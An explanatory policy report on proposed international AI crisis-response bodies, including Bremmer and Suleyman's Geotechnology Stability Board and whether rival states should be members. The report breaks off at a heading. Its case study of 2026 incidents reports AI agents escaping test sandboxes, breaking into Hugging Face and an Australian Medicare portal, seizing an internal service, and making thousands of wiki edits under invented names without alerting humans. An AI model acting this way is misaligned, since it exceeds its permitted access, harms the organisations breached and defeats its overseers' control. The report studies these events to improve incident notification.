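# International crisis-response bodies for AI, and whether rival states can be included

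## What an international AI crisis-response body would do

An international AI crisis-response body would receive warnings when an AI system fails dangerously or falls into the wrong hands, pass them to governments, and help governments act together while the crisis is still unfolding. No such body exists yet, but researchers and company executives have proposed several versions. Many draw on international finance, where the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in difficulty, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, include rival great powers among their members.

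An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts without authorisation. Most incidents are small enough for one company to handle. An *AI emergency* is an ongoing incident that no single state or company can contain. The systems of most concern are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China.

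Most policy on these models aims to prevent emergencies. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models, holding back their release and restricting their use, and neglect what happens when those measures fail. Mengesha attributes this neglect to incentives, because everyone benefits from preparedness but the companies that slow down or keep spare capacity bear its cost.

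Advocates usually want a *standing body*, one with permanent staff, procedures and contacts in place before an emergency begins. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, offers some evidence for this. It compares the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that governments did best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed. The support is somewhat indirect, because the study mainly examines how crises produce lasting rules afterwards, not how governments manage them at the time. It also covers only three cases. Mengesha adds that nuclear and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, while AI emergencies may move too fast and do too much damage for anyone to learn that way.

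### Five tasks

Crisis response covers detecting an incident, notifying others, judging its severity, coordinating the response and intervening directly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the one cybersecurity teams follow. When several states are involved, notification becomes a separate task, because those who detect the incident may be in a different country from those who must act on it.

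Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong. In 2026, for example, a company found that AI agents it was testing had broken into another organisation's systems. An international body would do little of this detection itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that detection currently depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with limited checking by outsiders.

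A *notification* is a formal warning from one government or company to another that an incident has happened. For example, a government official might call her counterparts abroad to tell them that a stolen model is running on servers in their countries.

Someone then has to judge how serious the incident is. Duty staff might decide that a faulty AI system at one bank is a local matter, while the same fault at forty banks in six countries is an emergency. A graded scale can help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* places isolated and sporadic incidents in deployed systems at level 2 of its scale. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. A scale still needs an *escalation threshold*, the written condition that moves an incident from national to international handling. Somani and colleagues found no clear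 threshold in the developers' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The body would then coordinate the response by dividing up the work. One country's AI safety institute might examine the model while cloud companies elsewhere search for copies of it and every government issues the same advice to the public.

Direct intervention means acting on the system itself, for instance by cutting off the computing power on which it runs. An international body would be less equipped for this than for its other tasks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that a cut-off is easier to carry out where the computers are located, and Gruetzemacher makes the legal point that containing a system spread across borders requires either coordination or violating other states' sovereignty. A body with no territory or police of its own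 would, in practice, have to ask the host state to cut off the computing power.

### How crisis response differs from science, standards and inspection

Most proposals for international AI organisations have nothing to do with emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of forty-nine proposals, sorts them into seven models by function.

| Model | What the institution does | An existing example |
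|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Brings states towards a common position | G7, G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors and inspects compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (safeguards) |
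| Stabilization and emergency response | Warns of emergencies and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent for a shared project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Spreads a technology to those without it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

An emergency desk works in hours or days, whereas a scientific panel, a standard-setter and an inspectorate work before anything goes wrong and can take their time. One proposal in the review would have a scientific panel on AI publish structural assessments every three years. Inspection regimes also mature slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, dates from 1957, and its inspection powers were still growing in 1997. The emergency desk also has a narrower job than an inspectorate,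 because it only has to establish what has happened and who needs to hear of it. Inspectors have to check whether a state is keeping its promises, which may require access to the state's most secret facilities.

One organisation can do several of these jobs, which causes some confusion. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and also has a role in warning states of nuclear accidents, so a call for "an IAEA for AI" can mean quite different things. Many of the "IAEA for AI" proposals that the Institute for Law & AI collected are for inspection and enforcement. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made such a call in February 2026, he had in mind a body that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

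The review defines the fifth model, stabilization and emergency response, as having three parts. Such an institution may look for weaknesses that could turn an accident into a wider breakdown. It may give early warning and coordinate the response, so that every government knows of the emergency and knows that the others know. It may also steady relations between states, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack.

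The existing institutions that the review lists under this model do different things. The Financial Stability Board brings together central bankers, finance ministries and financial supervisors, and mostly looks for weaknesses. The review describes the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction as focused on responses to natural disasters, though its name emphasises reducing risk beforehand. Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates alerts called red notices to its members, and these inspired one scholar to propose similar alerts about dangerous AI systems. The closest matches to an emergency line are the World Health Organization's power to declare a public health emergency of international concern and the procedure in the IAEA's 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The review classes both as promising but neglected in writing on AI.

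The review lists only two AI proposals under this model: a Global Foresight Observatory, which would help governments prepare for new technologies, and the Geotechnology Stability Board, which is inspired by finance. This count somewhat understates interest in crisis response, because proposals in other categories also include emergency functions. For example, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the review places under enforcement, includes early notification of emergencies.

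The Institute for Law & AI also objects to the whole model on the grounds that, once a dangerous system is in use, international countermeasures may be too hard to organise or may come too late. This seems a serious worry about intervention but a weaker one about notification. A warning that arrives a day late cannot stop the first breach, but it can still prompt other governments to check whether the same model is running in their hospitals and power stations.

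### The path of a warning

A warning would normally go from a private developer to its own government, then to the international body, and then to other governments. It can stop at any of these steps.

A developer may not detect an AI incident at all. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, written by Gomez and Machado for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, describes state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through national intelligence and investigative journalism. Somani and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify with little oversight.

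Perhaps more often, the developer sees only the early signs of an incident. If a model helps someone towards a chemical weapon, the company may have the conversation in its logs, but any attack would happen elsewhere. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and found that in most cases both require a report only after actual harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, becomes reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The paper found one exception in SB 53, which requires a report even without confirmed harm when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

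Even where developers have a duty to report, they may not have to do so quickly. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. That is reasonable for a regulator compiling a record but very long for an emergency. For imminent threats, a California Assembly analysis of the bill gives a limit of 24 hours, with the report going to law enforcement.

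The report then reaches a state agency, California's Office of Emergency Services, which must pass it on if it is to reach Washington. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law authorises the state to share reports with the federal government. Because this is permission and not an obligation, a warning could stop at the state agency without anyone breaking a rule. Even if it reaches a national government, it may be unclear which department should handle it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and, where possible, the specific office.

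The government would then have to be willing to report the incident to the international body. It may not want to embarrass a leading company or reveal how capable the company's newest model is. Other fields address this reluctance by requiring governments to report. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report certain health events within a fixed time, and the IAEA's shared terms for classifying incidents, which keep governments from having to argue about definitions during a crisis. No comparable arrangement covers AI worldwide, although the basis for one may be forming. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that European and American rules are converging on rapid incident reporting and graded responses, and that Chinese policy is moving in a similar direction.

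Finally, the body itself may fail to pass the warning on. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, only issue an alert, or discard it, and tried it on ten cases. They discarded a case of AI in military targeting because the procedure follows existing legal exemptions, which cover military systems. A real body would probably face the same exclusion, and rival states might find military incidents the most alarming.

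Warnings can also bypass official channels. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute much of the success of the response to WannaCry to informal contact between technical experts, who did not wait for political negotiation. They recommend diplomatic back-channels for AI, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Such contacts could pass on a warning when official channels are blocked, but only between people who already know whom to call.

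### Whether to admit rivals

*Rival states* are great powers in strategic competition, chiefly the United States and China in the case of AI. Any crisis-response body has to decide whether to admit both, and either decision has a serious drawback.

Excluding a rival state would leave a likely source of incidents outside the body's warning system. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI development, so a body without one of them would get no direct reports from a large part of the world's frontier laboratories. It would also lack the only country that could lawfully switch off a runaway system operating from data centres in the excluded state.

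Admitting a rival state to the body gives it sensitive information. A useful warning describes how a model failed, which safeguards it got past and perhaps what it could do afterwards. Defenders need these details, but anyone could also use them to provoke the same failure in another country's copy of the model or to measure a competitor's progress. Both sides fear exposure. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. That objection concerns inspection, however, and an incident warning would not normally require anyone to hand over a model.

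An international crisis-response body could choose its members in two basic ways. Under *inclusive membership*, rival states can join on the same written terms as allies. In a *club*, existing members choose whom to admit, usually states that already trust one another. The Institute for Law & AI describes the usual trade-off in its discussion of forums for political agreement. Broad groups move slowly and may settle for the little that everyone can accept, while a group that excludes China may produce a fractured and ineffective regime.

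Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams among allied countries' AI safety institutes, building on groups such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, because their members already trust each other and have agreements for sharing intelligence. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue for a global agency and contrast this with Altman's July 2026 proposal for a US-led forum.

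The choice need not be the same for all five tasks. A notification can be limited to the time, place and type of failure, which a government can send to a rival at modest risk. Joint technical work on a live system exposes far more, and American and Chinese engineers seem much less likely to do it together.

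## The 2026 agent breaches and how long it took to tell those affected

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, four of the largest American AI developers, each acknowledged that one of its models had got into a real organisation's systems without permission. In the best-documented cases the models were running as *agents*, meaning they worked through long tasks with no person approving each step. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of notification, because each time somebody had to discover what had happened, work out whose model was responsible and tell the affected organisation.

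OpenAI was responsible for the two cases with the most complete timelines. It told the AI platform Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to an attack there. It took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach of a health statistics portal, and the warning took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to try to solve the test's tasks.

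Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, though it did not know whose they were, and promised to contact any affected parties directly. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

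Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to help investigate the break-in by American models. They first tried commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the response, describes how they then ran GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own machines to rebuild the timeline.

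OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not at first connect the alert with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source of the breach, told Hugging Face that day and made the matter public on 21 July. On 26 August it published its full report, and the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

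OpenAI warned Hugging Face quickly once it understood what had happened, but it was slow to understand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to unusual activity by the agents, but staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff shut down an internal software service after finding that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

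None of the agents alerted a person either, and only a handful considered it. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another and about 700 taking part in the attack, according to Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026).

### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the access restrictions on Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the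 network.

Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June and the first notice came on 10 September, 84 days later. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time, because it was already the early hours of 19 June there when the breach occurred. The best record of those days comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

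Nobody appears to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past training and testing runs. On 26 August, the company published its Hugging Face report, with a plan for better incident response that included coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It emailed Australia on 10 September, 15 days after publishing the report and at least 29 days after its security team recorded the breach.

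OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began verifying the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. Services Australia also had a 24-hour security operations centre, but OpenAI had not written to it.

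On the same Tuesday, the agency reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber defence, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

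OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog's compilation of press reports and company statements. It also cites a Guardian report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. If so, Australia was responsible for part of the delay, because the agency took 12 days to follow up an email in which OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

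OpenAI apologised in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. OpenAI conceded there that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). It also said it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

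### Other disclosures

Another OpenAI incident began in May, when agents doing web research found a way to edit a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 invented names while the wiki's moderator tried to delete their pages. According to Simon, the public account came from outside investigators and Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

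Press accounts of the other developers' breaches give fewer dates. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The report also lists Meta among the developers that had admitted such a breach earlier in the year, but gives no details.

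In the table, "unknown" marks a date that these accounts do not give.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by Reuters |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
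| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |

The missing notification dates are the most serious gap. Without them, nobody can tell whether the 29 days OpenAI took to give notice in the Medicare case were unusually slow or fairly normal for the industry. A company could have warned its victims privately within hours and published months later, or the victims could have learnt of the breach from the newspapers.

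In the Medicare case, the developer had the essential facts a month before the government did. The victim was the first to know of the attack in the Hugging Face case, but only OpenAI could confirm whose agents were behind it. Companies, police and national agencies dealt with both incidents, and no international body appears in the published accounts of either. Albanese raised the Medicare breach directly with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. On the day Albanese announced the breach, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were addressing the UN Security Council about AI.

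### Which delays a standing body could have shortened

An international body could have done little to shorten the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. It would not have been reading OpenAI's test logs, and the Australian government's systems failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its past runs. A standing body could, however, ask every developer to do the same after one serious incident, which might have revealed some of the other cases sooner.

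The next 29 days look much easier to shorten, because OpenAI already had the facts and was choosing when to share them. A written deadline, even one as loose as California's 15 days, would have required a report by 27 August. OpenAI understandably wanted to finish its investigation first, since an incomplete account can alarm a government or turn out to be wrong. But a preliminary warning with the date, the system affected and the type of failure would have been enough for Services Australia to start checking its server.

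A standing body could probably also have saved several of the nine days after the email. With a current list of duty officers, it could have reached the Australian Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute on the first morning. Services Australia would still have needed time to confirm that the vulnerability was real. The day and a half that the email sat in the inbox, and the four days between confirmation and the news reaching the prime minister's office, were more avoidable.

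In the Hugging Face case, a standing body could have asked developers on 16 July to compare the attack with their own tests, and OpenAI might then have made the connection before 20 July. That would have been at most four days sooner, and the attack on Hugging Face was already over. But agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and an earlier match could have stopped them. A national body could have done this just as well, since both companies operate in the United States, so Australia's experience is better evidence for an international one.

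Even in the Medicare case, rivalry between states played no part. Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI had access to its senior politicians. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman earlier in September. The warning still came late and went to the wrong address. A response body made up only of allies would have needed to fix the same delays, so the case doesn't settle whether rivals should be included. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI might also have had to ask whether the US government wanted the email sent at all.

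Whether a body would take up a break-in at a statistics portal also depends on where it sets its escalation threshold. None of these breaches was clearly an AI emergency. The Medicare breach was over long before anyone knew of it, and Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems. The breaches are evidence of how fast a warning travels, but not of how well governments would work together while an incident was still spreading.

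### The missing shared procedure

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied how people communicate in disasters, argues that the wiki and Hugging Face incidents showed that the organisations responsible had failed to coordinate. News of both incidents came out late and unevenly. OpenAI acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour, and on 16 September it published its own framework. Simon objects that one company's framework does not bind the cloud providers, regulators and other laboratories that the next incident may involve.

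OpenAI's conduct offers some support for this. On 6 July, a day after staff found that agents had taken control of the internal software service, the company told JFrog, which makes the service, about the flaw the agents had used. Software firms have reported flaws to one another for decades and know roughly what such a report should contain. Nobody had a comparable routine for telling a foreign government that an agent had been inside its server, and that warning took at least 29 days. The difference is large, though the comparison is loose because old logs take longer to interpret than a live failure.

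Simon proposes a procedure that laboratories, cloud providers and regulators would write together. It would define a reportable incident, require companies to preserve the evidence and set terms for independent access to it. The last two respond to a problem with the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could redact the report by METR and Redwood Research and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. An international body would have the same difficulty checking a warning it received if only the company held the logs.

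This procedure is modelled on disaster response. Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers, whose countries were formally at war until 1994, developed a joint procedure for using social media in emergencies and coordinated their response to a simulated earthquake. In one cross-border exercise that Simon ran, the team using social media found about 95 per cent of the simulated casualties, against 86 per cent for a team using conventional methods. This is modest evidence for a shared channel, and everyone in the exercise wanted to communicate. Governments can report an earthquake without losing face because it is nobody's fault. A company that reports a break-in by its own agent admits a failure and may be sued, so a procedure for AI would probably need a duty to report as well as an agreed form.

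## The Geotechnology Stability Board proposal

Three years before the 2026 breaches, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board, an international body to deal with AI crises. Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running another developer, Inflection AI, when the proposal appeared. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), their article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, devotes only three paragraphs to the board. Eurasia Group published several one-page papers the same month, but readers must still infer much of the design.

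### Technoprudentialism

The proposal follows an approach called *technoprudentialism*, named after macroprudential policy in finance. A supervisor who checks banks one at a time can miss a danger they share. If forty banks have all lent heavily to the same property developers, each may look sound, yet all may fail together. Macroprudential policy looks for this kind of *systemic risk*, the risk that one failure spreads and disables a whole system.

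Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) proposes managing systemic risks from AI and other new technologies as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the BIS and the IMF do for finance. Authorities would identify and reduce these risks before they materialise, without holding back useful innovation.

An AI failure could spread in a similar way if, for example, hospitals in ten countries relied on the same faulty model. But Bremmer and Suleyman worry more about models being copied. They point out that Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its release in 2023. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) argues that AI is almost certain to spread, which makes criminals and rogue actors more likely to turn it into a weapon, and that responding to AI crises is a problem for every country.

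The Geotechnology Stability Board is one of three proposed institutions. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish the facts, an arrangement modelled on arms control would restrain competition between the United States and China, and the board would react when something went wrong.

### What the board would do

Before a crisis, the board would look for weaknesses and coordinate national and international authorities to fix them, much as the Financial Stability Board does in finance. It would also try to stop technology companies from avoiding strict rules by moving their legal home to a more lenient country.

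National regulators and international standard-setters would support this work, and the largest technology companies would take part directly. In *The AI power paradox*, a video commentary released the day after the article, Bremmer (2023) said that governments lack the expertise to act alone, though companies would not necessarily get equal votes. The article calls for a direct line between the board and the biggest companies.

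During a crisis, the board would pool its members' expertise and resources to stop the damage from spreading. Bremmer said in a television interview that it would respond "in real-time" and compared it to the international response to the 2008 financial crisis (Amanpour and Company, *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI*, 2023). He wanted AI institutions to be as open to rivals as the IMF and the BIS.

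The proposal does not describe step by step how the board would handle a crisis. The most specific power it gives the board is over models that anyone can download. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. This goes well beyond the powers of the Financial Stability Board, which cannot give its members binding orders.

The takedown power would also be hard to use. Removing a model from a website does not affect the copies that people have already downloaded. If the board ordered the removal of a model like GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in July, Beijing might suspect the board of protecting American companies, and defenders would lose a useful tool.

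### Are AI developers like systemically important banks?

In its papers, Eurasia Group argues that large technology companies matter to geopolitical stability in the same way that systemically important banks matter to financial stability. A bank is systemically important if its failure would badly damage the wider financial system. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since many businesses depend on a few AI developers and a serious fault at one of them could quickly affect several countries.

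It is less clear which companies would qualify. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) gives Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent as examples of firms with power comparable to that of major states. The list omits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were behind several of the 2026 breaches. Size and market power may be poor guides to which developer will cause an emergency.

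Bank supervisors also know far more about the companies they oversee. Banks regularly send them standardized figures on capital, loans and large exposures, and examiners can read internal files. The largest banks undergo stress tests and write plans for their own orderly failure. Supervisors can make a bank hold more capital, stop it paying dividends or close it. In March 2023 the Swiss government used emergency law to arrange UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse over a weekend, without a shareholder vote. Years of supervision had not kept Credit Suisse healthy, but the authorities could at least act once it was failing.

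Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge that AI regulators start from a much weaker position, because only the companies understand most of what they are building. Both men want authorities to have direct access to important models. In the television interview, however, Suleyman said the scientific panel would test and audit models. The board would then depend on a separate institution for the knowledge it needed in an emergency.

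Some AI authorities now have comparable powers, and the European Union probably comes closest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", evaluate the models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. They seem weaker for a model that a company is still testing in California, as was the case when the Hugging Face breach began.

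China also has binding rules on generative AI, although Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges that they are mainly meant to control information. But FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*.

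Even strong powers over a developer may not contain its model, because thousands of copies may keep running elsewhere after the developer closes. A closed bank, by contrast, makes no new loans. Smaller developers also catch up, and Bremmer and Suleyman note that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size. The comparison with banks therefore fits models that run only on their developer's own computers better than it fits the downloadable models that the board would have the power to remove.

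### Could the board sit above geopolitics?

In its paper on technoprudentialism, Eurasia Group claims that financial stability policy operates largely above normal politics because everyone recognises it as an essential public good, and argues that AI governance could likewise sit "above" geopolitics. Bremmer reasons in his commentary that Americans, Chinese and Europeans work together in the financial institutions despite their conflicts because a collapse would hurt them all.

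The claim is too strong even for finance, since the BIS cut off Russia's central bank from its services in 2022. It is even less justified for AI. According to the proposal itself, Washington and Beijing each fear the other gaining an edge in AI more than they fear the technology, and each tries to deny the other what is needed to build it. A shared fear of disaster may not outweigh that rivalry.

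Some evidence suggests that this rivalry need not prevent technical cooperation. The Institute for Law & AI cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones. A board might do fairly well at getting engineers to agree on a format for incident reports, but deciding whose model to take down would be a political decision even if the board's staff were technical experts.

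This difficulty may be why the proposal puts US–China competition in a separate arrangement. Under it, the two countries and their largest technology companies would accept monitoring of advanced chips and data centres, perhaps by a third party. In his commentary, Bremmer called US–China collaboration the hardest part of the plan and did not think anyone could set it up yet.

This division of labour is sensible for many emergencies, because a warning requires less trust than an inspection. The board would mainly target criminals and lone attackers, who threaten both governments.

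The board would still need China and the United States to cooperate even if the arms-control arrangement never came about, because Bremmer and Suleyman say that each of the three institutions needs the support of all the major AI players. They also list state-sponsored actors among the threats that justify the board, so it might have to judge whether one of its own members was behind an attack. The proposal offers no way to handle an incident in which China or the United States blames the other.

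### What the proposal leaves open

| Question | What the authors propose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Companies take part, though not necessarily with equal votes, and states keep a final veto | Whether one state could use the veto alone |
| Admission | Joining is easy and leaving is costly | Who approves new members, and what leaving would cost |
| Funding | Nothing | Who pays, and whether companies may contribute |
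| Legal powers | Government support and authority to remove dangerous models | Whether this requires a treaty or new national laws |
| Speed | A response in real time | Who declares a crisis, and on what evidence |

Whether members should have a veto is probably the hardest of these questions to settle. If China and the United States could each block a decision, the board could do little about an incident in either country without that country's consent. If neither had a veto, it is hard to see why they would join.

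### Criticism and later history

Few people have criticised the board specifically. The Institute for Law & AI says emergency-response bodies in general have drawn few critiques because few have been proposed. Its own concern that countermeasures may come too late also applies to the board. Bremmer and Suleyman partly agree, since their first principle is that governance should prevent harm rather than repair it afterwards. The board's preventive work partly addresses this concern, but only if the board has access to models before they fail.

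The Carnegie paper does not discuss the board specifically, but it raises two further problems. It observes that people who propose AI institutions list models from other fields but seldom examine whether those models fit. This criticism seems to apply to the board, because its proposers assert the comparison with finance in a few sentences and never test it. The paper also argues that near-universal membership is poorly suited to current rivalries, although that argument is about agencies that set standards, not crisis response.

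Carnegie also cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent for starting with a club. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. Neither Bremmer nor Suleyman appears to have replied to any of these criticisms.

The broader idea soon reached the United Nations. In December 2023, the interim version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* suggested a "techno-prudential model" for AI risks to global stability, grounded in human rights. It estimated that an emergency response capacity, including off-switches, would take 36 months to establish. The endorsement was not entirely independent, because Bremmer was a rapporteur for the advisory body, as GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* disclosed. The same month, he and Suleyman restated their principles for governing AI in *Building Blocks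 for AI Governance* (2023), an article in the IMF's magazine F&D, but did not mention the board.

Bremmer has since become gloomier about US–China cooperation. In 2023 he expected it would take "a few slaps in the face" before the two countries worked together on AI, and hoped leaders would prepare before then. In a clip from the 2026 Munich Security Conference, GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*, he said there was "literally zero trust" between them on AI. He still thinks oversight must extend beyond Washington and its allies, and in July he again compared AI to financial crises in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026).

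According to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), by late September, after the Medicare breach became public, he thought a major crisis was likely before any serious policy response. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly conclude that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, a board of this kind would be created too late to help with the crisis that prompted it.

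The FSB itself has begun work on AI in finance. In June 2026 it consulted on twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The practices cover how a bank's directors should oversee AI and how its staff should manage a system from development to deployment. They do not cover the supervision of frontier developers.

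## The International Monetary Fund and its rival members

The IMF, whose openness Bremmer wanted AI institutions to copy, has 191 members. It lends to members running short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts. It can act despite its members' quarrels mainly because a loan needs only a majority of the votes cast, and no rival state has enough votes to block one. The biggest changes to the Fund need 85 per cent of all votes, which gives the United States a veto over them.

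### How the rivals joined

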